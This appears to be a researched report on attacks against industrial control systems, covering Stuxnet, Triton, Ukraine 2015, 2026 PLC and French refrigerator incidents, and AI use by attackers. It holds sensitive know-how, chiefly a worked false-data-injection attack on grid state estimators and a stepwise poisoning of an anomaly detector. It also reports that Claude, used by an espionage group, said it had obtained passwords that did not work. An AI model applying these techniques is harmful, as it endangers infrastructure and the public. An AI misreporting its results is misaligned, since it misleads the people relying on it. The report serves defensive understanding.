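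The attackers in the Polish case used their access within weeks or months, whereas prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it later. The best-known accusation of prepositioning concerns Volt Typhoon. US agencies confirmed in the February 2024 advisory that the group had entered the office networks of several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They assessed "with high confidence" that it was positioning itself to move into OT and disrupt services in a crisis or conflict. CISA repeated the assessment in a later fact sheet (2024).

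Once inside a network, the group logs in with real passwords and uses the administration tools already there, and it seldom installs malicious software. This practice, called living off the land, makes its activity look much like the staff's. In some networks, the agencies found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

The agencies infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from what it did inside its victims' networks. Spies normally keep copying information. After obtaining passwords, Volt Typhoon did little except explore and occasionally steal the passwords again to make sure it had working ones. In one victim's network, it probably took diagrams and documents about SCADA systems and electrical switchgear. The agencies also thought its choice of victims didn't fit ordinary espionage.

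This is good evidence that the group was interested in disruption, but that is still an inference about its intentions. The advisory describes no case of the group interrupting a service, and an intelligence service could want documents about switchgear without planning to disrupt anything. The agencies may have stronger evidence that they haven't published. A victim has little reason to wait until the group's purpose is known before responding, because the same access could be used for spying or disruption.

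It is less clear how far the group has moved from offices into plants. The 2024 advisory reports one confirmed compromise in which the group reached a control system and was in a position to reach another. Robert Lee, co-author of the two-stage model and head of the security company Dragos, has since said that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon got "inside the control loop" at US utilities in 2025, according to press coverage reposted on SoylentNews. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, and none of the agency statements described here confirms his account.

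*CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) describes an April advisory that names Volt Typhoon among groups that route their attacks through other people's hacked routers and cameras. According to *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (Help Net Security, 2026), researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen reported in October that the group had also broken into systems that administrators use to manage many devices at once. An intruder who controls such a system can skip moving from machine to machine, which took nine months at the water utility.

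The latest official statement on prepositioning, also from October 2026, is broader than the 2024 assessment. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, including OT, "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing". His statement appears in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, an article about a Chinese company accused of supporting other hackers. He didn't name Volt Typhoon, so the statement doesn't show whether that group has entered more plants.

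### What access proves

An intruder inside a network does not yet control a physical process. At the American water utility, Volt Typhoon may have been able to log in to systems that ran wells and treatment plants. The advisory doesn't report that the group used this access or knew how the pumps would respond if it did.

The intruder at the smaller Polish plant went further and stopped a turbine, which required access to its controller and the ability to halt it. Running the turbine outside its limits while the operators saw normal readings would have required altering the control logic and knowing much more about the plant. The intruder also tried and failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because of incomplete reconnaissance of the network.

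Even so, an intruder can do damage without understanding the process or intending any harm. Control equipment can be fragile, and Assante and Lee warn that just scanning a plant's network may disrupt its communications. An intruder looking for the waterworks' pump could accidentally cut the link to the tank, and the utility could not easily tell this from an attack.

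## How intruders change a physical process and deceive its operators

If an attacker cuts the link to the waterworks' tank, the pump still works as its engineers programmed it. To flood the street, an intruder has to change what the pump does and keep the staff from noticing long enough for the flood to happen.

### Five effects on a process

Investigators describe the results of an attack on a plant in terms of a few effects. At the waterworks they would look like this:

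- Loss of view: the operator can no longer see the process, because the display has gone blank or stopped updating.
- Loss of control: the operator can no longer change the process. Pressing "stop" on the display does nothing.
- Altered commands: the equipment receives instructions that staff did not give, such as a higher set point.
- False readings: the display or the PLC receives measurements that don't match the water in the tank.
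- Disabled safety functions: the float switch that cuts the pump's power no longer works, or the high-level alarm stays silent.

In the Polish attack, grid operators could no longer monitor or control wind and solar farms, though the farms kept generating electricity. In the summer of 2026, intruders locked the staff of waterworks in small Midwestern towns out of their control panels, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*. Such attacks are disruptive but hard to miss, because an operator with a dead screen knows that something is wrong and can send somebody to look at the tank.

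Altered commands and false readings give less warning, especially together. In the earlier example, the intruder raises the pump's upper set point above the rim of the five-metre tank. The water rises by half a metre an hour, so the tank will overflow two hours after the level passes four metres, where the pump should stop. If the display is accurate, the operator sees 4.1 metres after the first twelve minutes and has most of the two hours left to switch the pump off. If the intruder falsifies only the display, the PLC still stops the pump at four metres. The operator might miss a burst pipe, but the tank is safe unless someone acts on the false reading. If the intruder does both, the operator sees nothing wrong and has no reason to switch the pump off before the tank overflows.

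The effect of a false reading also depends on where the intruder inserts it. A change made between the PLC and the display deceives only the operator, but if the intruder makes it between the sensor and the PLC, the PLC acts on the false reading too. If the PLC always receives a reading of three metres, the reading never reaches the level at which the PLC stops the pump, so the pump keeps running even though nobody has altered a command or a set point.

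### Ukraine, 2015: altered commands in plain sight

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that the intruders had spent months in the companies' networks and stolen passwords that let them log in remotely as employees. That afternoon they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect substations to the lines. Zetter reported in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Wired, 2016) that an operator at one company watched the cursor move across his screen and could not regain control of it.

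The intruders concentrated on slowing the repair and did not try to hide the blackout, which would have been impossible. They overwrote the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers, interfered with backup power and flooded call centres with calls. A distributor learns partly from its customers which streets have lost power, so this denial of service deprived it of information as well as frustrating customers.

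Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within several hours. Opening a breaker is a routine operation that leaves the equipment intact. The intruders had planned the campaign carefully, but the command that caused the blackout required little knowledge of electrical engineering.

### Stuxnet: altered commands behind normal readings

The attackers behind Stuxnet wanted to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, without the staff at Natanz discovering the cause. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two versions of the attack, which popular accounts often merge.

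The older version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then during the attack played them in a loop to the controller's own program, which passed them on to the operators. The replayed readings deceived the plant's automatic protection as well as its staff.

The later version, which made Stuxnet famous in 2010, changed the centrifuges' speed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), an analysis of the code by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reports that Stuxnet drove the motors about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, waited about a month, then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. This version had a simpler disguise. It suspended the controller's normal program, which also updated the speed on the display, so the display kept its last normal value. Langner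 remarks that the staff could have heard the machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) based the best-known estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, on inspectors' reports of how many machines Iran had removed. Their title, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, is a question because machines of that type also broke down without sabotage.

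The attackers had to know how the plant grouped its centrifuges, which valves and sensors served each group and how much stress the rotors could bear. Replaying recorded sensor readings deceives operators only while the process is supposed to be steady. An operator who opens a valve and sees no change in pressure will become suspicious, and so will one who compares the recorded readings with those from an instrument the intruder doesn't control.

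### False readings that agree with one another

Power-grid operators make that kind of comparison automatically. They measure more quantities than they strictly need, and a program called a state estimator calculates the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. If even the best fit is poor, the program treats one or more of the readings as wrong. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can defeat this check.

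In the simplified model they used, the readings depend on the state of the grid as follows:

> z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and z is the list of meter readings. The matrix H is a table of numbers that shows how each reading depends on each unknown. The lines' electrical properties and the substations they connect determine these numbers. The last term, e, is ordinary measurement error.

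The estimator chooses the state, written x̂, that makes the squared differences between the actual and the predicted readings add up to as little as possible. The remaining mismatch is the residual, and the program raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold:

> x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz
>
> residual = ‖z − Hx̂‖

Real estimators give accurate meters more weight, which complicates the formula but doesn't change the result. Suppose an attacker picks any false change c in the state, works out a = Hc, and adds a to the readings. The estimator then calculates:

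> new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
>
> new residual = ‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The estimate shifts by exactly c, but the residual doesn't change. The false readings don't set off an alarm, however large c is, because they match what the meters would have shown if the grid really had changed by c.

A grid with three substations is enough to see this at work. The unknowns are the voltage angles at substations 1 and 2, which measure the timing of their alternating voltage against that of substation 3. In the simplified model, the power flowing along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. With suitable units, a meter on the line from 1 to 3 therefore reads x₁, one on the line from 2 to 3 reads x₂, and one on the line from 1 to 2 reads x₁ − x₂:

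> H = [1 0; 0 1; 1 −1]

The true state is x = (10, 4). Without measurement error, the untampered readings are (10, 4, 6). An attacker wants the operators to believe that the first angle is 12, so c = (2, 0) and Hc = (2, 0, 2).

| | Readings | Estimated state | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest meters | (10, 4, 6) | (10, 4) | 0 |
| Only the first reading altered | (12, 4, 6) | (11.33, 4.67) | about 1.15 |
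| First and third readings altered | (12, 4, 8) | (12, 4) | 0 |

An attacker who alters only the first reading creates a contradiction. If the angles were 12 and 4, the third meter would read 8, but it reads 6. The estimator's compromise fits none of the three meters exactly and leaves a residual of 1.15. Whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold, which operators must set high enough to tolerate ordinary errors. In this grid, altering the first reading alone by an amount d leaves a residual of about 0.58d, so with a threshold of 0.5, an attacker could shift it by almost 0.87 without setting off the alarm. If the attacker alters the first and third readings by the same amount, the readings remain consistent and the threshold no longer limits the size of the change.

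The attacker needs to know H, which requires an accurate and current plan of the grid. He must also control every meter whose reading has to change, and change them all in time for the same calculation. In the example he needs two of the three meters, and any two will do. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved more generally that with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct a false change that leaves the residual unchanged. For a grid with 1,000 meters and 300 unknowns, that would be 701 meters. But an attacker who can choose which meters to take over may need only a handful, because a change at one substation affects only the readings taken at and around it.

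An attacker who can add to the readings as they pass doesn't need to know their true values, but one who can only replace them has to know roughly what they would have been.

Several things make the attack harder in practice. A real grid's equations are nonlinear, so false readings calculated from a simplified linear model leave some residual, which tends to grow with the size of the falsification. A control-room engineer may also question why the load on a line has jumped when nothing has happened in the area. The attack changes only the control room's picture of the grid, so to cause harm it has to lead a person or a program into a bad decision, such as rerouting power away from a line that is not overloaded. The intruders in Ukraine did not need this kind of attack because they could open the breakers themselves.

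### Triton: the safety system as the target

The float switch at the waterworks would stop the pump regardless of what the PLC and the display were doing. Petrochemical plants have a similar safeguard in safety controllers, which monitor pressures and temperatures and shut the process down before something bursts or catches fire. In 2017, intruders at a plant in Saudi Arabia attacked these controllers with custom malware that the security company FireEye named Triton.

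That December, FireEye described the attack in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON" and Cause Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure*. The intruders took over the workstation from which engineers program the safety controllers and tried to load their own logic. The controllers' redundant processors compared their programs, found a mismatch and shut the plant down safely. The owner investigated the shutdown and found the malware. The controllers also had a physical key that can block reprogramming, but according to their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, somebody had left the key in the position that allows reprogramming.

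A working version would have let the intruders make the safety system shut down a plant that was running safely, which is expensive, or fail to shut down one that had become dangerous. FireEye thought they wanted more than a shutdown, because they could have caused one immediately but kept trying to install working logic instead. That inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the group knows what the finished attack would have done, or when.

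Disabling a safety system has no effect while the process runs normally. The waterworks could run for years with a dead float switch, as long as the pump always stopped at four metres. Harm occurs only when something else goes wrong, whether by accident or because the same intruder also changes the set point. The loss of protection is therefore hard to notice, and an attacker seems to gain little from disabling a safety system alone unless they have plans for the rest of the plant.

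### American controllers in 2026

Stuxnet and Triton were each built for one type of plant by people with time and money. A 2026 campaign against American PLCs combined several of the same effects with much more ordinary means. The main public account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI and six other US agencies published in April and updated on 22 July. Since at least March, intruders had disrupted PLCs in local government, waterworks and the energy sector.

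The intruders looked for PLCs exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the project file, which holds a PLC's program and configuration, so they could study what the device did before changing it. Then they altered or deleted parts of the program and manipulated the data on operator displays. According to the FBI, their changes "disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to staff.

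The July update reports that intruders at one American victim loaded a project file that kept the logic for the equipment's normal work but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping it within safe limits. At the waterworks, a PLC changed this way would still start the pump at two metres but ignore the order to stop at four. The change resembles a backdoor that leaves a model's accuracy on clean inputs intact, because staff who check the plant's normal operation will find nothing wrong.

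Some of the changes were in reusable modules, blocks of code that engineers write once and call from many places. Altering one block changes every function that relies on it, while the main program looks the same. In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices, intruders replaced the valid program with their own. Staff are likely to notice a replacement sooner, because a pump that has lost its program stops doing its job.

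The confirmed damage is modest. The agencies say the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". They don't give the number of victims, and they report no injuries or destroyed machinery. They also don't explain what happened at the plant whose safe limits the intruders overrode. The plant may have come close to an accident, or an engineer may have found the file before it did any harm.

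The agencies also do not report an attack on a separate safety system like the one in Saudi Arabia. The intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic in the PLCs' own programs. A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would still have worked. A small utility that relies on one PLC both to run the pump and to stop it in an emergency would have had no emergency shutoff.

### Refrigerators in France

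On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. On 9 November the French Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, a joint body of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the armed forces' cyber command and two intelligence services, reported at least 15 fires and extensive losses of food (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the attack also hit small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*).

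Press accounts differ on how the intruders made the supermarket refrigerators heat up. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* describes them resetting target temperatures to 50°C, but also mentions reports of a constant defrost cycle. Adevărul's *Franța acuză Iranul de atacul cibernetic care a afectat sute de supermarketuri*, a Romanian article that cites CNN, reports that investigators found activated defrost cycles.

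The two accounts are compatible, and the second explains more. A higher target temperature would normally just stop the cooling, and the food would warm to room temperature. But many commercial freezers have electric heaters that come on briefly to melt ice from the cooling coils, and a freezer stuck in its defrost cycle would leave them running. That would explain how cold rooms went from −27°C to more than 50°C, as Proto Thema reports, and probably also the fires.

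The intruders also disabled automatic alerts, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*. The manager of a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thought that the attack there began at about 11 p.m. He heard of it at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded by sprinklers that the heat had set off. None of these accounts mentions false temperatures on the displays. With the alerts disabled and the shop empty, the intruders had little need for them. The attack went unnoticed for about five hours, longer than a false reading delayed the waterworks' operator.

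The losses are usually put at "tens of millions of euros", but the origin of that figure is not entirely clear. The head of the Intermarché chain gave it on television soon after the attack, and The Straits Times attributes it to a supermarket owner. The French foreign ministry used it for the food losses in a statement paraphrased in Shorouk News' *فرنسا تتهم إيران بشن هجمات إلكترونية استهدفت 700 موقع تجاري*. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* credits it to the coordination centre's report. These may all be the same early estimate. The figure is at least plausible, since 20 million euros would be about 29,000 euros a site, and a large shop can easily hold that much chilled and frozen food.

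ANSSI also found the same intruders in Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants at the same time. It called the effects there "moderate" in its press release, quoted in Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks*.

Assante and Lee argue that two plants with the same controllers can need different attacks, which makes planned physical damage laborious. Supermarket freezers are an exception. They do the same simple job everywhere, and frozen food predictably thaws if the heaters stay on. Once the intruders knew how to change one controller, they could repeat the change at hundreds of sites without studying each shop. Getting in was also easy. Laurence reports in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that ANSSI's director told the French Senate some of the equipment was open to the internet behind weak passwords. The attack started more fires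 than any other incident described here, and it needed far less engineering than Stuxnet.

A second wave followed in early November. The Straits Times reports that it hit more than 100 establishments, and Martin says it reached at least 11 European countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *The New 'Cold' War* lists Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Finland, Ireland and Estonia among the countries affected. The wave also hit meat suppliers in Britain. The French report doesn't cover this wave, and when the report appeared, the authorities had not established a direct link between the two waves. The Pentagon is also investigating refrigeration failures in August at shops on at least six American military bases, but has not officially concluded that a cyberattack caused them.

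The November intruders also reached cold stores at three sites of the French national blood service, where they raised the temperature and defrost settings. Staff noticed the rise quickly, corrected it and moved some of the blood to other units, and the service avoided serious consequences.

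## Machine learning inside infrastructure, and AI as the attacker's tool

Staff at the French blood service noticed the rising temperatures quickly. A larger plant with hundreds of sensors may use a machine-learning model to monitor them, and an attacker can try to corrupt what the model learns. An attacker can also use AI to find controllers and write programs that interfere with them. The two threats have little in common. Researchers have poisoned plant detectors in experiments, whereas US agencies have seen intruders target working controllers with AI-written programs.

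### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Many detectors of abnormal behaviour train only on normal operation, because a plant has plenty of records of it and few or none of attacks. Suppose the waterworks uses one to monitor its pump's vibration. The average reading in the training data is 10, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 above the average. Vibration changes as the pump ages, so every week the engineers retrain the detector on the past week's readings, leaving out any that set off an alarm.

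An intruder who controls the vibration sensor wants the detector to ignore a reading of 20. The intruder first reports 13 all week, just low enough to avoid an alarm. Retraining raises the average to 13 and the limit to 16. A week of 16s then raises the limit to 19, and a week of 19s raises it to 22. The intruder can now stop falsifying the readings and run the pump in a way that ruins its bearing, and no alarm will sound when the true vibration reaches 20.

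The engineers could prevent this by making the original clean readings half of every training set. The average would then never pass 13, and the limit would never pass 16, however patient the intruder was. But the detector also couldn't adjust to genuine ageing beyond that point, even though the engineers retrain it for that purpose.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tried a gradual attack of this kind on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at a Singapore university. The data cover 51 sensors, pumps and valves, recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar sequences less accurately than familiar ones, so a large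 error suggests that something is wrong.

The team simulated seven of the attacks, each of which falsified a tank's water-level readings to make the tank overflow or run dry. Their attacker could falsify only one sensor but knew everything about the detector, including when its owners retrained it. The simpler of two methods moved the false readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raised no alarm. It succeeded for six of the seven attacks, whether the detector examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. It needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a long stretch of falsified readings. The seventh attack, in which the reported level fell slowly, needed one or two samples at the detector's default threshold. When the team halved the threshold, the method worked for this attack only against the detector that examined two readings at a time.

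Part of the weakness came from a threshold that was set too loosely. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could have cut it to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms on this plant's data. In a test on artificial signals, the larger attack needed 62 samples against two detectors with different sequence lengths running together, compared with 8 and 5 against the detectors separately.

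The experiment used recorded data, so it did not show how the plant would respond to the poisoning. In the team's threat model, the PLC receives the same false water level as the detector. It would have switched pumps at the wrong moments during the poisoning, and staff might have noticed before the poisoning had altered the detector enough to miss the attack. The poisoned data was also often larger than the original training set, so a real attacker would need time, and normal changes in the plant might undo the poisoning's effect.

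*Can't Boil This Frog*, a paper from earlier in 2020, also used SWaT data and concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". For three attacks, adding two related sensors to the model prevented poisoning completely. That makes sense, because false data from one sensor would contradict the others, which is also why a lone false meter reading fails in a power grid. The two papers used different test conditions, and together they suggest that poisoning a plant detector is possible but depends heavily on how its owners set it up.

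An attacker might instead tamper with stored records before engineers train the detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added readings from SWaT attacks to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent of the clean data. They also tried adding random noise to normal readings, which did little harm. They scored the detectors by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are real. Four of the detectors show the range of results:

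| Detector | F1, clean training | Attack readings missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis (looks for broken correlations) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest (tests how easily random cuts separate a reading from the rest) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

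Contaminating 1 per cent of the training data reduced the first detector's score from 0.88 to 0.40. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42 per cent of attack readings even when its training data was clean, so a plant that chose it for its robustness would have weak detection in everyday operation.

The largest drops in detector performance probably overstate the danger. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so an attack reading in the training set could have been recorded within seconds of one in the test set. A nearest-neighbour detector would then match the test reading to an almost identical one mislabelled as normal. To get the same effect, a real attacker would first need records of the same attack on the same plant.

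Power grids use similar models. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) ran poisoning experiments on a German testbed against intrusion detectors and a model that classifies electrical disturbances. He found that tools meant to explain a model's decisions can help an attacker poison it efficiently. This is a problem because European law is pushing operators of critical infrastructure towards such tools.

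None of these studies cites a case of a poisoned detector in a working plant. Successful poisoning would be hard to discover because it keeps the alarm from sounding. But the intruders in the known incidents had simpler options. Those who attacked American PLCs in 2026, for example, deleted or altered the alarm logic directly.

### Official advice on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) reports that the first of the four principles is to understand the particular risks of AI in operational technology. Under the guidance, operators should also assess whether the business needs AI, establish who governs it, and monitor its performance with a person able to step in.

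The risks CISA names include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. The waterworks can correct drift by retraining its detector, but retraining also gives an intruder a way to influence the detector. An engineer who compared each new average with the original would catch the jump from 10 to 13 if they had other evidence of how the pump was really vibrating.

### AI-written programs for Siemens controllers

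On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that intruders were using AI to write programs for attacking Siemens PLCs. According to their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026, AA26-231A), the intruders look for internet-exposed controllers with outdated software or with weak or factory-set passwords. They use AI to turn public information about the controllers into scripts built on a freely available software library. The scripts can change a controller's memory as well as read it, and security staff may overlook them because they imitate engineers' monitoring tools. The targeted models include safety controllers.

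The agencies describe the activity mainly as reconnaissance and capability development, in which the intruders refine their scripts against particular models and study the plants that use them. The intruders have also written data to controllers, which the agencies think may have been a test or prepositioning. The advisory warns of stopped production, damaged equipment and accidents. It reports no cases of these, but doesn't state that none occurred.

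The NSA and its partners write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack scripts. That is plausible, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know AI wrote these scripts.

AI has also sped up the search for a way in during other real attacks. In May the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to OT. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that there was no evidence the intruder reached the control systems, and that the AI had devised no new way of breaking in.

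Anthropic had described a more automated campaign in November 2025. It said a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The aim was espionage, not interference with equipment. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. Claude sometimes said it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so the attackers had to check its results.

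### What models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Month in 2026 | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
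| The Last Ones | As above | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | As above | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April revealed little about its industrial skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range. But AISI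 had given the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

Zero Energy is a harder test and, despite its name, contains no power station. The goal was to take over the administrator's account in a company's research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise, and that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run by the newer Astra took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars.

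The test computers had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

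The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells security services, ran a test in a setting closer to a real plant. It built a mock factory in its laboratory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, and told the AI models only which network addresses they could target. The models met all eight goals Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from the network's edge to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it, though people had to approve any physical action first. The models mostly used factory-set passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but more slowly.

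### Do attacks on infrastructure still need a state?

These results suggest that anyone with an AI subscription can now write the tools and find a route to the controller, which once took an intelligence service. They would still need to know the particular plant. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, note that attackers in past operations spent as long as seven months in a network before acting.

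Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not help weaker ones. They were considering models trained on a plant's own records, which an attacker must first steal. Today's language models weaken that prediction because they already contain much general engineering knowledge. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one model identified a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers during a fault, and found a way to impersonate the equipment the relay was trying to contact.

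But general knowledge doesn't include the depth of the waterworks' tank or the height of its float switch. The security company Frenos supplied ten models with information and tested them on planning attacks against water and power systems. The best three produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, but models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Moving a robotic arm, as in Booz Allen's test, is also much easier than sabotaging equipment slowly and covertly, as Stuxnet did.

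Many attackers don't need that precision. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The French freezer attack relied on weak passwords and a change that worked at hundreds of sites. Because this kind of disruption already required little skill, AI mainly lets attackers make more attempts against more types of equipment.

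The attackers' identity doesn't establish what an attack requires either. France blames Iran for the freezer incident, and US agencies link the attacks on American PLCs to Iran, but neither campaign appears to have needed a state's resources. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002, the most automated of the real campaigns described here, was a state operation. None of these incidents involved someone without state backing using AI to cause planned physical damage at an unfamiliar plant, which would be better evidence for the claim.

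## How attackers stay anonymous and how they are identified

The claim that Iran attacked French supermarkets has three parts: which machine sent the commands, which group operated it, and which state or employer directed the group. Herbert Lin drew much the same distinctions in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016). Different purposes require different information. A shop can block the machine's address without knowing who used it, and a security company that recognises the group can warn its clients what to expect next. Prosecutors have to name a person, and a foreign ministry that wants to punish a government has to connect that person to that government.

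Attackers hide where they are connecting from by working through other people's machines. At the large heat and power plant in Poland, CERT Polska traced logins to hacked servers and to Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic by relaying it through volunteers' computers. An address in one victim's records therefore often leads only to another victim, and investigators then need that victim's records, if any survive.

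At the smaller plant, the laboratory recovered nothing from the wrecked controller through which the intruder had entered, so CERT Polska worked backwards from the stopped turbine. Its analysts first thought the controller had been open to the internet, but they ruled that out and then used a phone company's logs to trace the intruder to a wind farm. They could trace the intruder no further than the wind farm's wiped firewall, and the team's follow-up report names no attacker.

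### Clues and how to fake them

| Evidence | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers, domains and hacked routers | The same operators ran an earlier attack | Groups rent, share and steal servers |
| Code | The same programmers wrote an earlier tool | Anyone with a copy of the tool can reuse parts of it |
| Working habits, such as hours, targets and methods | A time zone, or an employer's interests | Attackers can set a clock wrongly or imitate published reports |
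| Language traces | The operators' mother tongue | Attackers can paste in foreign words |
| Intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants | Who gave the orders | Outsiders cannot check it |

Usually, only intelligence provides direct evidence of who gave the orders. Without it, investigators identify a group and rely on earlier work that tied the group to a state, so a mistake in that work carries over to each new case.

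Attackers have faked several of these clues. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and used them for its own spying. In 2017 the security company BAE Systems found Russian words in malware it linked to North Korea, but they were misused so badly that a native speaker probably hadn't chosen them.

The most elaborate known example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that wiped the organisers' computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The Games' website went down and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security companies soon found that the malware resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools. One clue that seemed almost conclusive came from a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program, showing which tools built it. The record in Olympic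 Destroyer exactly matched one from a wiper used by Lazarus, a North Korean group.

Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the record with the rest of the program. The record described tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools were current. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus wiper. The copied record contradicted the other clues, as the single false meter reading contradicted the other readings in the three-substation grid.

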